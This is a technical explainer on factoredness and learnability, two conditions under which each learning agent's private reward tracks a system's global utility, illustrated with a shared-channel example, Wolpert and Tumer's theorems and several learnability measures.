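# Factoredness and learnability: when an agent's own reward tracks the collective objective

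## Why not reward each agent for its own success, or for the team's?

Factoredness and learnability are two conditions on the rewards of learning agents that share one system. They come from the problem of designing those rewards. Many engineered systems consist of parts that make their own decisions, such as routers in a data network, satellites in a constellation, rovers on another planet, or jobs on a shared computing grid. The engineer cares about one measure of the whole system, such as the total traffic delivered, but each part learns from its own reward. The engineer therefore has to choose rewards that lead the agents to raise that measure as they pursue them, because with badly chosen rewards the agents may become very good at earning reward while the system gets worse.

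In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward in future. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to find out by trial and error.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, reject using a single learner to run the whole system because the space of possible policies is too large to search. Twelve devices with two options each have 4,096 joint actions, and each additional device doubles that number. Giving each device its own learner keeps the individual problems small, but the designer must then choose a reward for each learner.

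The joint action z lists what all the agents do; z_i is agent i's part of it, and z_-i is everyone else's. The global utility G(z), which Wolpert and Tumer call "world utility", is the designer's measure of how well the whole system does. Agent i's private utility g_i(z) is what agent i tries to increase. It depends on all of z because what one agent gets usually depends on what the others do.

The world utility G comes from outside the system. As Wolpert and Tumer remark, a national economy has no built-in world utility, though an observer may declare gross domestic product to be one. People's private utilities are largely fixed, and an antitrust law can only add incentives to what people already want. A designer of artificial agents, by contrast, can write each agent's private utility g_i from scratch.

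Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium to predict where such agents end up. It is a joint action from which no agent can raise its private utility by changing only its own action, that is, g_i(z_i, z_-i) ≥ g_i(z_i′, z_-i) for every agent i and every alternative action z_i′. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *A Survey of Collectives* that large systems of learners are seldom exactly at an equilibrium. The equilibrium is still a fair guide to the direction of learning, because agents there gain nothing by experimenting individually. It need not be good for the group or for any agent in it.

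### Twelve agents on one channel

Suppose twelve agents can each send on a shared channel or stay silent. With x agents sending, each sender earns 10 − x, because the messages slow one another down. A silent agent earns 0. The global utility is G = x(10 − x), which peaks at 25 when five agents send.

Suppose each agent tries to maximize its own earnings. A silent agent that sees x others sending would earn 10 − (x + 1) = 9 − x by joining them.

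| Agents already sending (x) | Each sender earns | G | Next agent's gain from joining | Change in G if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | +5 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | +4 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | +3 | −3 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | +2 | −5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | +1 | −7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −11 |

Agents gain by joining until nine are sending. The ninth gains 1 but lowers G by 7. With nine senders, a newcomer would earn 0 and a sender that quit would lose 1, so no agent can gain by switching. Ten senders are also an equilibrium, since each earns 0 whether it sends or not, and an eleventh would lose 1. No other number of senders is stable, so selfish agents bring G to 9 or 0.

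A newcomer gains 9 − x but lowers the utility of each of the x agents already on the channel by 1, so G changes by (9 − x) − x = 9 − 2x. The newcomer's private utility includes only the 9 − x and omits the loss of x to the other agents.

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, find the same omission in the rule by which many routers choose links. A router that picks the fastest path for its own packet ignores the delay that packet causes to other routers' traffic. In some networks, this omission means that adding a link slows everybody down, which is Braess' paradox. Their smallest example has two routers with one packet each. A shared link has a total delay of x³ when x packets use it, and each router also has a second link with a delay of 2 for one packet. A router alone on the shared link would have a delay of 1, so both choose it, and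 their total delay is 8 instead of the 4 they would have had on their second links. A router that noticed the real delay would switch, so this mistake can be corrected. The channel agents are not making a mistake of this kind. At nine senders, each agent has correctly judged that it is already doing the best it can, so it has no reason to switch.

Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay. Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so they overgraze the pasture.

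Better learners do not necessarily improve the collective outcome. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed repeatedly for a resource that could serve only C of them at a time. Each agent was built on a small language model (a program that predicts text). When demand stayed within C, the agents that had tried to use the resource scored 1 and those that had held back lost 1. When demand exceeded C, these scores were reversed. Each learning agent adjusted a single number that set how far it followed or opposed its model's forecast of demand.

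When the capacity C was less than about half the number of agents, learning made matters worse. Agents that used the resource at random, with probability C/7, overloaded it least, and agents that had identical models and learned overloaded it most. This comparison somewhat favours the random agents, since Johnson built the right rate of use into them. At C = 1, in the most elaborate version, the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, because an agent scores by staying out of an overload whether or not it did anything to prevent one. With ample capacity the order reversed, and learning agents with diverse models nearly eliminated overload.

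Other recent papers study language-model agents in the same kind of game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that such agents coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents that provide image, text, video, code and voice services request computing power from one server. Requests that are rational for each agent can together overload the server.

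### When the private utilities add up to G

The channel agents' private utilities already add up to G, so adding that requirement would not change the agents' incentives. Each of the x senders earns 10 − x and the silent agents earn nothing, for a total of x(10 − x).

Such cases belong to a wider class that Wolpert and Tumer call "weakly trivial" systems. A system is weakly trivial if any possible history that is at least as good as another for every agent also gives at least as high a G. For joint actions, this means that if g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) for all i, then G(z) ≥ G(z′). The class includes every system in which G is the sum of the private utilities, the utility of the worst-off agent, or any other quantity that never falls when the private utilities rise.

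Weak triviality guarantees that whatever helps everybody helps the whole, but a designer would want more than this, because the guarantee covers only changes that leave no agent worse off. A selfish learner does not limit itself to such changes. When the ninth agent joins the channel, for example, it gains 1 and eight others lose 1 each, so the guarantee does not apply.

It also doesn't bring about the changes it does cover. In the equilibrium with ten senders, everybody earns 0. If five of them stopped, those five would still earn 0 and the other five would earn 5 each, so G would rise from 0 to 25 and nobody would be worse off. But no agent gains by quitting first. One sender can quit without losing anything, but with nine left, the next to quit would lose 1.

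The twelve agents would do better still by taking turns, five at a time. Each would then earn 25/12 per round on average, or about 2.1, which is more than twice what even a sender earns when nine send. But in any given round, any one of the seven waiting agents could earn 4 by sending out of turn.

Wolpert and Tumer use road traffic as an example. Each driver's private utility is how quickly that driver arrives, and G is the sum of these utilities, so the system is weakly trivial. Rush hour still occurs. Metering lights on the ramps, or fines for misusing carpool lanes, improve the flow because they change what a driver gains from a selfish move. Wolpert and Tumer conclude that weak triviality gives no assurance about G, and that such a system can readily drift to a minimum of G.

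Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, saw this in a simulation of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle by the economist W. Brian Arthur about a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. In their version, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights a week, and the agents who came on the same night split that night's reward equally. The agents' rewards therefore added up to the global reward, but the global reward was poor and fell further as the agents learned.

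Weak triviality is useful where agents can refuse changes that hurt them. When agents trade goods they own, two agents exchange only if both gain, and everyone else's goods stay the same. No trade makes anyone worse off, so G cannot fall below its starting value, though it may stop well short of its best. Agents already on the channel, however, cannot refuse a newcomer who hurts them.

### Paying every agent the global utility

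*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) concludes from the tragedy of the commons that agents should not be too selfish and should consider the world utility. The team reward takes this furthest by making the world utility every agent's own reward (g_i = G).

In theory, this solves the channel problem. An agent that joins x others changes its own reward by 9 − 2x, the full effect on G. Joining raises its reward when at most four others are sending, and quitting raises its reward when six or more agents are on the channel. The only stable number of senders is therefore five, which gives G = 25.

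Learning agents, however, have only the rewards, not the formula. Suppose an agent stays silent in a round in which eight others send, and everybody receives 16. In the next round the agent sends, but three of the eight stop, so six agents are sending and everybody receives 24. The agent's reward rose by 8 when it started sending, so it will tend to send again. But its sending lowered the group's reward by 1, since the five others alone would have produced 25.

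Among twelve agents, such accidents may average out over enough rounds. Wolpert and Tumer argue that in a large group, the effects of everyone else's actions drown out those of any one agent, which then learns badly or not at all. The bar simulations partly support this. Wolpert and colleagues found that the team reward worked well with few agents, but that its results after a fixed number of weeks weakened as the number of agents grew. Given enough time, the 168 agents did reach the best global reward, so in that experiment the team reward slowed learning but did not prevent it.

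Tumer and Wolpert compare the team reward to stock options. Options tie an employee's pay to the value of the company, and they tend to work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee's good work has hardly any visible effect on the share price.

Rewarding every agent with G also has a practical drawback, because somebody has to compute G and send it to all of them. In a data network, each router would need to receive the throughput of the entire network at every step. Designers often split a system among separate agents because they cannot gather and distribute that much information.

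Selfish rewards give the agents a clear enough incentive, but the better they follow it, the closer they come to nine or ten senders, which is the wrong outcome. The agents struggle to find the right outcome under the team reward, even though its incentive leads there.

### What a private utility has to do

Wolpert and Tumer worked on this problem at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their 1999 report surveys economics, game theory, population biology, statistical physics and other fields. They found that most of these fields tackle what they call the forward problem, which is to predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their rules. An engineer faces the inverse problem of choosing the agents' goals so that the desired behaviour follows. Wolpert and Tumer called the systems they had in mind "collective intelligences", or COINs. A COIN is a large collection of interacting programs,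 typically reinforcement learners, with little or no central communication or control, and with a global utility that rates the result.

They wanted a private utility in such a system to have two properties. One is factoredness, which means that when an agent changes its own action and everyone else's stays the same, its private utility goes up exactly when G goes up. Other agents may lose from the change as long as G rises. Rewarding each agent with its own earnings on the channel violates this from the sixth sender onward, since the sixth sender gains 4 while G falls by 1.

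A private utility should also be learnable, meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to the actions of others, so that the agent can tell from its reward whether it did well. The team reward G is factored by definition, since each agent's private utility is G, but in a large group it is hard to learn from.

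## When does a gain for one agent have to be a gain for the whole?

Factoredness is a condition on pairs of joint actions that differ in one agent's action only. Take any agent i and any two joint actions z and z′ in which all the other agents do the same thing, so that z_-i = z′_-i. The private utilities are factored if, for every such agent and every such pair,

sgn[g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)],

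where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. When one agent alone changes its action, its private utility and G must both rise, both fall or both stay the same. The two changes can differ in size.

Wolpert and colleagues write the same condition with inequalities: g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′). *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which trains teams of language-model agents that act one after another, describes a factored utility as one that ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's reward does, for any fixed actions of the agent's teammates. Game theorists would call such a system an ordinal potential game, with G as its potential.

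The condition must require that g_i rise whenever G rises and that G rise whenever g_i rises. If it required only that G rise whenever g_i rises, a reward of 7 for every action would satisfy it, since that reward never rises, but the agent would have no reason to choose one action over another. If it required only that g_i rise whenever G rises, the constant reward would fail, but g_i could still vary among actions that give the same G. The agent would then have a reason to switch between actions that are equally good for the group, and its switching could unsettle the other agents with no benefit to the group.

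The condition fails on the channel from the previous section, where each agent's private utility is its own earnings. The ninth sender, for example, gains 1 while G falls from 16 to 9. With x others already sending, a newcomer's gain and the change in G have the same sign when x is at most 4, and also when x is 10 or 11, where joining hurts both the newcomer and the group. The signs differ for every x from 5 to 9, and one such x is enough to break the condition.

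A toll fixes this. Wolpert and Tumer mention tolls on network links as one way to replace agents' goals with new ones. Suppose each sender on the channel pays 1 for each of the x other agents sending. Its private utility is then (9 − x) − x = 9 − 2x if it sends and 0 if it stays silent, so joining changes its private utility and G by the same amount.

With the toll, the private utilities no longer add up to G. When five agents send, each has 1, for a total of 5, while G is 25. The system is also no longer weakly trivial. When six agents send, each has −1 and the silent agents have 0. When nobody sends, everyone has 0, so every agent's private utility is at least as high as with six senders, yet G falls from 24 to 0. The untaxed earnings are weakly trivial but not factored, so neither condition implies the other.

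### The general form of a factored utility

Wolpert and Tumer proved in their 1999 report that all factored private utilities have one general form. For joint actions, the theorem is that the private utilities are factored if and only if, for each agent i, there is a function Φ_i with

g_i(z) = Φ_i(z_-i, G(z)),

where Φ_i strictly increases in G for each fixed z_-i. Once the other agents have acted, agent i's action can affect its private utility only through G, and a higher G always means a higher g_i.

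When each agent has finitely many actions, the proof is short. Suppose first that g_i has this form. If agent i switches actions while z_-i stays fixed, the only argument of Φ_i that can change is G. Since Φ_i strictly increases in G, g_i rises, falls or stays the same exactly when G does.

Now suppose that the private utilities are factored, and fix z_-i again. Two actions of agent i that give the same G must also give the same g_i, so each value v that G can take, given z_-i, goes with exactly one value of g_i, which we call Φ_i(z_-i, v). If v and v′ are two such values with v > v′, then by factoredness an action that gives G = v has a higher g_i than one that gives G = v′, so Φ_i(z_-i, v) > Φ_i(z_-i, v′). Φ_i is therefore strictly increasing in G, as the theorem requires.

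The private utility with the toll fits this form because it equals G − x(10 − x), and the subtracted term depends only on the other agents. That term is what the x other senders would have achieved without agent i.

The designer has a lot of freedom under the theorem, because Φ_i can be a different function for each z_-i. A designer could give agent i three times G when an even number of others are sending, and half of G plus 100 when an odd number are, and the reward would still be factored. Adding a bonus for a particular action can break factoredness. If every agent receives G plus a bonus of 2 for sending, the sixth sender gains 1 although G falls by 1. A bonus of ½ would keep the reward factored on this channel, because joining always changes G by at least 1, so the bonus is too small to reverse the sign of the change.

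The 1999 version of the theorem has a slightly stronger condition than necessary. It requires Φ_i to have a positive slope in G, but g_i = G³ is factored even though its slope at G = 0 is zero. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) requires only that Φ_i be strictly increasing in G. Its proof uses no derivatives, so it covers discrete actions as well as continuous ones.

### Systems that change over time

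The original theorem also covers systems in which actions can have consequences much later. Wolpert and Tumer replace the joint action with the system's whole history, which they call a "worldline". It contains the state of every agent at every moment, including internal details such as the learning program the agent is running. The system evolves from each moment to the next by deterministic laws, and both G and g_i are functions of the whole worldline.

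To test for factoredness at a given moment, one changes only agent i's state at that moment, keeps the past fixed, and lets the system run on. The other agents may react, so their later states can differ between the original and changed histories. Factoredness requires g_i and G to change in the same direction over the full histories. For example, a router that sends its packets a different way changes the load on routers further along, which may then change their own choices. The change in G includes all of these effects.

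In the theorem, the past and the other agents' states at the moment of the change take the place of z_-i. The condition has to hold only for histories that the system's laws allow. A private utility that has the required form on every conceivable history is therefore factored whatever the laws are. Requiring the form only on possible histories still guarantees factoredness and gives the designer more utilities to choose from, but the designer has to know something about the laws to find them.

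A private utility is also easier to get wrong when agents act over time. A quantity that describes only the other agents may still depend on agent i's earlier action, because the others have reacted to it. *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson, 2001) addresses this problem for agents whose first moves set off a longer process. Each agent's private utility is G minus a correction that depends on the resulting history. This utility is guaranteed to be factored for every choice of correction function only if the function's inputs are independent of the agent's first move.

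Suppose two agents start with moves a and b, and one step later the second agent's state is a + b. A correction based on that state contains a, so the first agent could raise its private utility by shrinking the correction instead of raising G. When the process is linear, as it is here, Wolpert and Lawson subtract the first agent's known contribution from the observed state, which leaves b, so they don't have to rerun the process to find out what would have happened without that agent.

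Deshmukh and colleagues handle reactions differently. In their teams, each agent sees what the agents before it did. Their definition of a factored utility still holds the actions of all teammates fixed, including teammates who act later. They account for the later agents' reactions separately, when they work out how much credit an agent deserves.

In the 1999 framework, an agent may also have different private utilities at different moments. Each can be factored at its own moment even if the agent's earlier choices make its later goals harder to reach. Wolpert and Tumer's example is a person whose lifetime G weights early rewards far more than late ones. That person may be right to live extravagantly now and be worse off later.

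### "Intelligence" as a percentile

Learning agents often fall short of their best action, so it is useful to know what factoredness implies for agents that are only fairly good. For this purpose Wolpert and Tumer define a measure that they call "intelligence". It has nothing to do with reasoning ability. An agent's intelligence at z for a utility U is the share of its possible actions that would have given no more U, with the other agents' actions fixed:

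ε_i,U(z) = (number of actions a with U(a, z_-i) ≤ U(z)) / (number of actions open to agent i).

The count includes the action the agent took, so an agent that takes its best action has an intelligence of 1. In the bar problem, an agent that picks the third-best of the seven nights has an intelligence of 5/7 if there are no ties, since its own night and the four worse ones count. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, give an example with a continuous range of actions, where 60% of the range would have given the agent a worse result, so its intelligence is 0.6.

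The general definition lets the designer give some actions more weight than others, or leave some out. If the count covers only the actions an agent considers, an intelligence of 1 means the agent has chosen the best of those. If it covers only small changes to the current action, an intelligence of 1 means no small change would help.

The raw value of the utility is a poor measure of how well an agent has chosen, because it depends on the units and on what everyone else did. A sender on a crowded channel may get a low utility even when it has made the best available choice. Wolpert also rejects the common method of subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, because the result can change when a utility is transformed in a way that preserves its ranking of the actions. The percentile depends only on that ranking, not on how the agent arrived at its action, so an agent that picks its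 best action by luck also gets a 1.

An agent has one intelligence for its private utility and another for G, and on the untaxed channel the two can be very different. The ninth sender has an intelligence of 1 for its own earnings but only ½ for G, because G would have been higher if the sender had stayed silent.

In a factored system, the two intelligences are always equal. If the other agents' actions are fixed, g_i(a, z_-i) ≤ g_i(z) holds exactly when G(a, z_-i) ≤ G(z), so both counts include the same actions. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions* defines a factored system by this equality. When there are finitely many actions, all of which count, this definition is equivalent to the sign condition. A better action always has a higher intelligence, so if the intelligences agree for every action, the rankings agree too.

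It matters that the equality holds for every action. The 1999 report defines factoredness at a single history, comparing that history with its alternatives but not the alternatives with one another, which Wolpert notes is a weaker requirement. Suppose an agent has three actions A, B and C, with G equal to 5, 3 and 1 and the private utility equal to 5, 1 and 3. The private utility passes this test at A, because B and C are both worse than A on either measure. But an agent that has so far tried only B and C would prefer C, which is worse for G. The equality fails at B, where the agent's intelligence is 2/3 for G and 1/3 for its private utility.

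Since the intelligences are equal, an agent that learns to do better by its own reward also does better for the group, as long as the other agents' actions stay the same. An action that does at least as well as 90% of the alternatives for the agent also does at least as well as 90% of them for G.

However, a percentile doesn't measure how much G is lost. If an agent's ten actions would give G values of 100, 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, the second-best action has an intelligence of 0.9 but gives a G value 91 lower than the best action. Wolpert writes that a factored system with high intelligences will be close to a local maximum of G. In this example, that is true only if closeness is measured by rank rather than by the value of G.

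### Equilibria of a factored system

At a Nash equilibrium, every agent takes a best action given what the others do, so its intelligence for its private utility is 1. In a factored system, its intelligence for G is then also 1, so no agent can raise G by changing its own action alone. Conversely, if no agent in a factored system can raise G by changing only its own action, none can raise its private utility that way either, and the joint action is a Nash equilibrium.

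A joint action with the highest possible G is therefore always an equilibrium of a factored system. If there are finitely many joint actions, at least one has the highest G, so the system has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. With the toll, five senders on the channel are an equilibrium, which they were not before. A sixth would lose 1 by joining, and any of the five would lose 1 by quitting.

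When actions are continuous, an equilibrium of a factored system need not be a local maximum of G, although the early papers describe it as one. Suppose two agents each choose a number, x and y, and both receive G = 3xy − x² − y². The point x = y = 0 is an equilibrium because G is −x² if only x changes and −y² if only y changes, so neither agent can gain alone. It is not a local maximum, because G rises to t² if both agents choose the same small nonzero number t. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, claim only that G cannot increase along any single agent's coordinate, and Wolpert makes the same correction in his 2003 chapter.

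A factored system can therefore have equilibria at which G is well below its best value. Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 report defines a condition that would prevent this. A system is "coordinated" if, whenever every agent's intelligence is at least as high in one possible history as in another, G is at least as high too. No intelligence can exceed 1, so every Nash equilibrium of a coordinated system would have the highest possible G. The condition is demanding, and road traffic doesn't meet it. If drivers behaved as if there were metering lights on the ramps, each would be making a worse choice for themselves, but traffic as a whole would flow better. The report bases its designs on factoredness and doesn't develop the mathematics of coordinated systems.

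### What factoredness does not guarantee

Factoredness does not limit how much one agent's gain can lower the private utilities of others. On the channel with the toll, four senders have 3 each. When a fifth joins, it gains 1 and G rises from 24 to 25, but the original four drop from 3 to 1 each, so the sum of the private utilities falls from 12 to 5. The designer of software agents does not need private utilities to be high for their own sake, because they are only training signals. The drop would be a serious objection if the agents were people who had to live on what they received.

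The condition also covers only one agent changing at a time. Suppose again that four agents are sending and eight are silent. Each silent agent would raise both G and its own private utility by 1 if it joined alone. But if all eight join in the same round, each of the twelve senders earns −2 before the toll, and G falls from 24 to −24. Learning agents usually adjust at the same time, so such a collision is quite possible, particularly if they all learn from the same past rounds.

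One way round this is to treat several devices as a single agent. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, an early paper in the same line of work, gives a version of the condition for groups of agents, called "subworlds". If the eight silent devices formed one agent with a factored private utility, that agent would lose by sending from all eight at once. But it would have to learn about 256 actions instead of two. Another way is to update the agents one after another, as Deshmukh and colleagues do within each batch of training data, so that each update changes only one agent.

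An agent with a factored utility can also lower G on average when it has to act before it knows what the others will do. Factoredness compares the agent's actions for one fixed z_-i at a time, and agreement in each case does not ensure agreement on average. Suppose four others are sending half of the time and eight others the rest of the time. Joining changes G by +1 in the first case and −7 in the second, so it lowers G by 3 on average. Now let the agent's private utility be 10G when four others are sending and G when eight are. This utility is factored by the theorem, but joining changes it by +10 or −7, an average gain of 1.5, so an agent that learns from its average reward will join. The problem does not arise if the private utility is G plus or minus a term that depends only on the others' actions. Joining then changes the private utility by exactly as much as it changes G in each case,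 and therefore on average.

Finally, an agent may learn almost nothing from a private utility even if it is factored. If a designer added to G a term a thousand times as large that depended only on what the other agents do, the result would still be factored, but the agent's own effect on it would be almost impossible to detect. The team reward has a milder form of this problem. Wolpert and Tumer point out in their routing paper that factoredness gives no reason to prefer any other factored utility to the team reward, so the designer needs a separate criterion to choose between them.

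Learnability, or how clearly an agent's utility responds to its own action, sometimes matters more than factoredness. In simulations with 50 agents, Wolpert and Lawson compared factored private utilities with more learnable ones that were not exactly factored. The collective consistently did better with the more learnable utilities.

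## How clearly can an agent see its own effect on its reward?

Suppose G is the sum of 100 agents' contributions, which vary independently from trial to trial, each with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has two actions, and the better one adds 1 more to G than the other. Under the team reward, the agent sees only G, so it has to detect a difference of 1 in a total that also varies with the other 99 agents' contributions.

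The variances of independent contributions add, so the other 99 contributions together have a standard deviation of √99, or about 9.95. If the agent tries each action n times and compares the average rewards, the difference between the averages has a standard error (its typical random error) of √(2 × 99/n). The true gap of 1 equals two standard errors when n = 8 × 99 = 792, so the agent needs about 800 trials of each action. The better action has the higher average only 59% of the time after ten trials of each, and 76% of the time after 100.

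The designer can remove that noise by subtracting the other 99 contributions from the agent's reward. One trial of each action is then enough if the agent's own contribution depends only on its action. If that contribution also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs eight trials of each action.

Under the team reward, the number of trials an agent needs grows in proportion to the number of other agents, from 72 per action in a group of ten to about 8,000 in a group of a thousand. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the other agents behave the same way throughout. In a group of a hundred, the other 99 agents may well learn to act differently over 1,600 rounds. The average reward for an action the agent tried mostly in early rounds will then reflect different conditions from the average for one it tried mostly in later rounds.

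In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert simulated 100 agents that each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set. The aim was for the devices' errors to cancel out. Over 200 time steps, agents with the team reward had difficulty learning and did worse than a simple search that generated new combinations and kept any improvement. Agents with a less noisy reward did best.

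### Learning in noise and acting in noise

In their 1999 report, Wolpert and Tumer distinguish two effects of noise. Noise makes it hard for an agent to learn from its reward. It also makes it hard for the agent to choose well after learning ends, because much of what matters to the agent depends on choices it cannot see in advance.

Suppose the channel has four other senders half of the time and eight the rest of the time. An agent that cannot see how many others are sending maximizes G on average by staying silent. But in the rounds with four others, silence is the worse of its two actions, so its intelligence in those rounds is only ½.

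Wolpert and Tumer expected a private utility that depends less on the other agents to help an agent both learn and choose actions. If the designer reduces that dependence by subtracting from the collective objective G a term that depends only on the other agents, the change can help only with learning, because the action that is best on average stays the same. To do better than that action, the agent would have to observe more of what the others are doing.

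### Four measures

Ideally, a designer would choose the private utility with which the agents reach the highest intelligence. Wolpert and Tumer give two reasons why this is impractical. Intelligence is a percentile, so raising the utility of one action lowers the percentiles of others, and a designer cannot raise intelligence for all actions at once. It is also very hard to predict which of two utilities a given learner will learn better, even for someone who knows the learner's program in detail. They therefore use learnability as a stand-in that depends much less on the learner.

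Their first definition is a ratio of two averages (integrals, in the general case). For joint actions, the learnability of a utility U for agent i at z is

Λ_i,U(z) = average of |U(z_i′, z_-i) − U(z)| / average of |U(z_i, z_-i′) − U(z)|.

The numerator is how much U typically changes when agent i switches to another action z_i′ and the others keep theirs. The denominator is how much U typically changes when the others switch to z_-i′ and agent i keeps its action. The designer decides which alternative actions to include and how much weight each gets. Rescaling U or adding a constant to it leaves the ratio unchanged.

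The toll on the channel makes an agent's utility somewhat more learnable than the team reward. Suppose an agent is sending along with four others, and in the alternatives each of the other 11 agents sends or stays silent with equal chance. If the agent stops sending, its utility changes by 1 under either reward. When the others change, the team reward changes by 5 on average and the utility with the toll by about 3.6, so the learnabilities are 0.20 and 0.28. The difference is much larger for a silent agent. Its utility with the toll is 0 whatever the others do, so the denominator is 0 and the learnability is infinite. A utility's learnability therefore depends on the joint action, and a designer has to look at the joint actions that are likely to occur.

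When actions are continuous, the designer can use slopes instead of averages:

λ_i,U(z) = ‖∂U/∂z_i‖ / ‖∂U/∂z_-i‖.

Differential learnability, λ, is the length of the gradient of U with respect to the agent's own action, divided by its length with respect to everyone else's actions. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a linear approximation to learnability near z. It doesn't require choosing alternatives to compare with z, but its value depends on units. If agent i's action is a distance, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres divides λ by 100. Only the ratio of two utilities' λ values at the same z is therefore meaningful, such as the ratio of about 11 that Wolpert and colleagues calculated for two rewards in the bar problem.

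The gradient form has two other weaknesses. First, the slope of an agent's utility is normally zero at its best action, so λ is zero there however clear the reward is. Wolpert and Tumer therefore recommend averaging λ over joint actions at which the agent could still do better. Second, the gradient form can miss the benefit of letting an agent see part of what the others are doing. With the ratio of averages, the designer can lower the noise by restricting the alternatives to those that fit what the agent sees, but the gradient form has no set of alternatives to restrict.

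In 2001, in *Optimal Payoff Functions*, Wolpert and Tumer turned the comparison upside down and called the result "opacity":

Ω_i,U(z) = average of [ |U(z_i, z_-i′) − U(z)| / |U(z_i′, z_-i) − U(z)| ].

The other agents' effect is now in the numerator, so lower opacity is better. Opacity is roughly the inverse of learnability, but it averages ratios, whereas the 1999 definition divides one average by another. When two actions have almost the same utility, one of those ratios becomes enormous and can dominate the opacity, even though confusing the two actions would do almost no harm.

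The version from 2003 starts from the agent's training set, which is its record of the actions it has taken and the rewards it received. For two actions a and b,

Λ_f(U; a, b) = |E(U; a) − E(U; b)| / √(average of Var(U; c) over the agent's actions c),

where f gives the weight of each action c in the average. Wolpert and colleagues calculate the expected values and variances from what the training set implies about U. The numerator is the gap between the rewards the agent can expect from the two actions, and the denominator is the spread in its reward when its action stays the same. Wolpert points out that this is the quantity statisticians maximise in Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two groups of data.

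This version is closest to the calculation for 100 agents. If the spread is that of a single reward and the trials are independent, the gap reaches two standard errors after 8/Λ² trials of each action, so halving the learnability quadruples the number of trials needed.

The table shows all four measures for the 100-agent example, at a joint action where the other agents' total equals its average. For the gradient form, each agent's contribution is the number it chooses.

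| Measure | Team reward | Other 99 contributions subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability, ratio of averages | about 1/8 | infinite |
| Learnability, gradient form | about 1/10 | infinite |
| Opacity | about 8 | 0 |
| Learnability, 2003 version | about 1/10 | infinite |

### Does a more learnable reward lead to better choices?

Wolpert and Tumer proved that the expected value of opacity limits how close an agent's expected intelligence can come to 1. Low opacity is necessary for consistently good choices but does not guarantee them, since a poor learner can fail to learn from a clear signal. Wolpert and Tumer add that the bound is usually tight in practice.

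A stronger result holds for the 2003 measure. If one private utility has higher learnability than another for every pair of the agent's actions, then, with suitable scaling, the first gives the agent higher expected intelligence.

The scaling matters because multiplying all the rewards by a constant can change how an agent behaves without changing learnability. Many of the simulations used agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/T), where the "temperature" T sets how much they experiment. With estimated rewards of 0 and 1 and T = 1, such an agent picks the better action 73% of the time. If the designer multiplies both rewards by five, the agent picks it 99% of the time. Tumer and Wolpert warn that a better signal-to-noise ratio helps only if it does not come from weakening the signal. If subtracting a term cut the noise from 10 to 0.01 but also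 cut the gap between the two actions' rewards from 1 to 0.01, learnability would rise tenfold, yet an agent with T = 1 would choose almost at random until the designer rescaled its reward. Wolpert mentions that performance can fall substantially when designers subtract a term from G without rescaling the result.

A more learnable reward often works over a wider range of temperatures, so the designer can set the temperature less carefully. Wolpert and Tumer saw this in a bar problem with 60 agents, where the team reward did well over a narrower range of temperatures than the most learnable reward.

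The result for all pairs of actions rests on assumptions about the learners, because no such rule can hold for every conceivable learning algorithm. Wolpert sets out three:

- If new data separate the likely rewards of every pair of actions more clearly, and in the right direction, the agent will choose better.
- An agent's data reflect its private utility closely enough that the designer can predict its choices as if it knew that utility.
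- If a new utility would improve the agent's choices on data collected under the old utility, it will also improve them when the agent collects its data under the new one.

These are plausible for any learner that is reasonably suited to its task. The theorem also has a more technical condition, that changing from one utility to the other may only shift the distribution of rewards for each action and stretch all the distributions by one common factor. Wolpert considers this a fair approximation in many systems, but warns that where it fails badly, a more learnable utility may do worse than the team reward.

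### What learnability leaves out

Wolpert and Tumer meant learnability as a guide for choosing between utilities, and did not expect it to predict how well an agent will do. It doesn't account for the quirks of each learning program or the size of the problem. An agent with 256 actions has far more to try than one with two, even if every pair of actions is equally easy to tell apart.

A utility can be perfectly learnable and still useless to the designer. If every agent on the channel received 1 for sending and 0 for staying silent, each agent's reward would depend only on its own action. All twelve would quickly learn to send, and G would be −24.

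### The central equation

In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer put learnability and factoredness into one formula, which they call the "central equation". Let s stand for everything the designer can set, including the private utilities. Let ε_g be the list of all the agents' intelligences for their private utilities, and ε_G the list of their intelligences for G. When the agents have finitely many actions, the equation is

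P(G | s) = Σ P(G | ε_G, s) × P(ε_G | ε_g, s) × P(ε_g | s),

where the sum runs over all possible values of the two lists. It follows from the rules of conditional probability, so it holds for every system. The designer wants an s that makes high values of G likely, and the equation splits that task into three parts, which are easiest to read from right to left.

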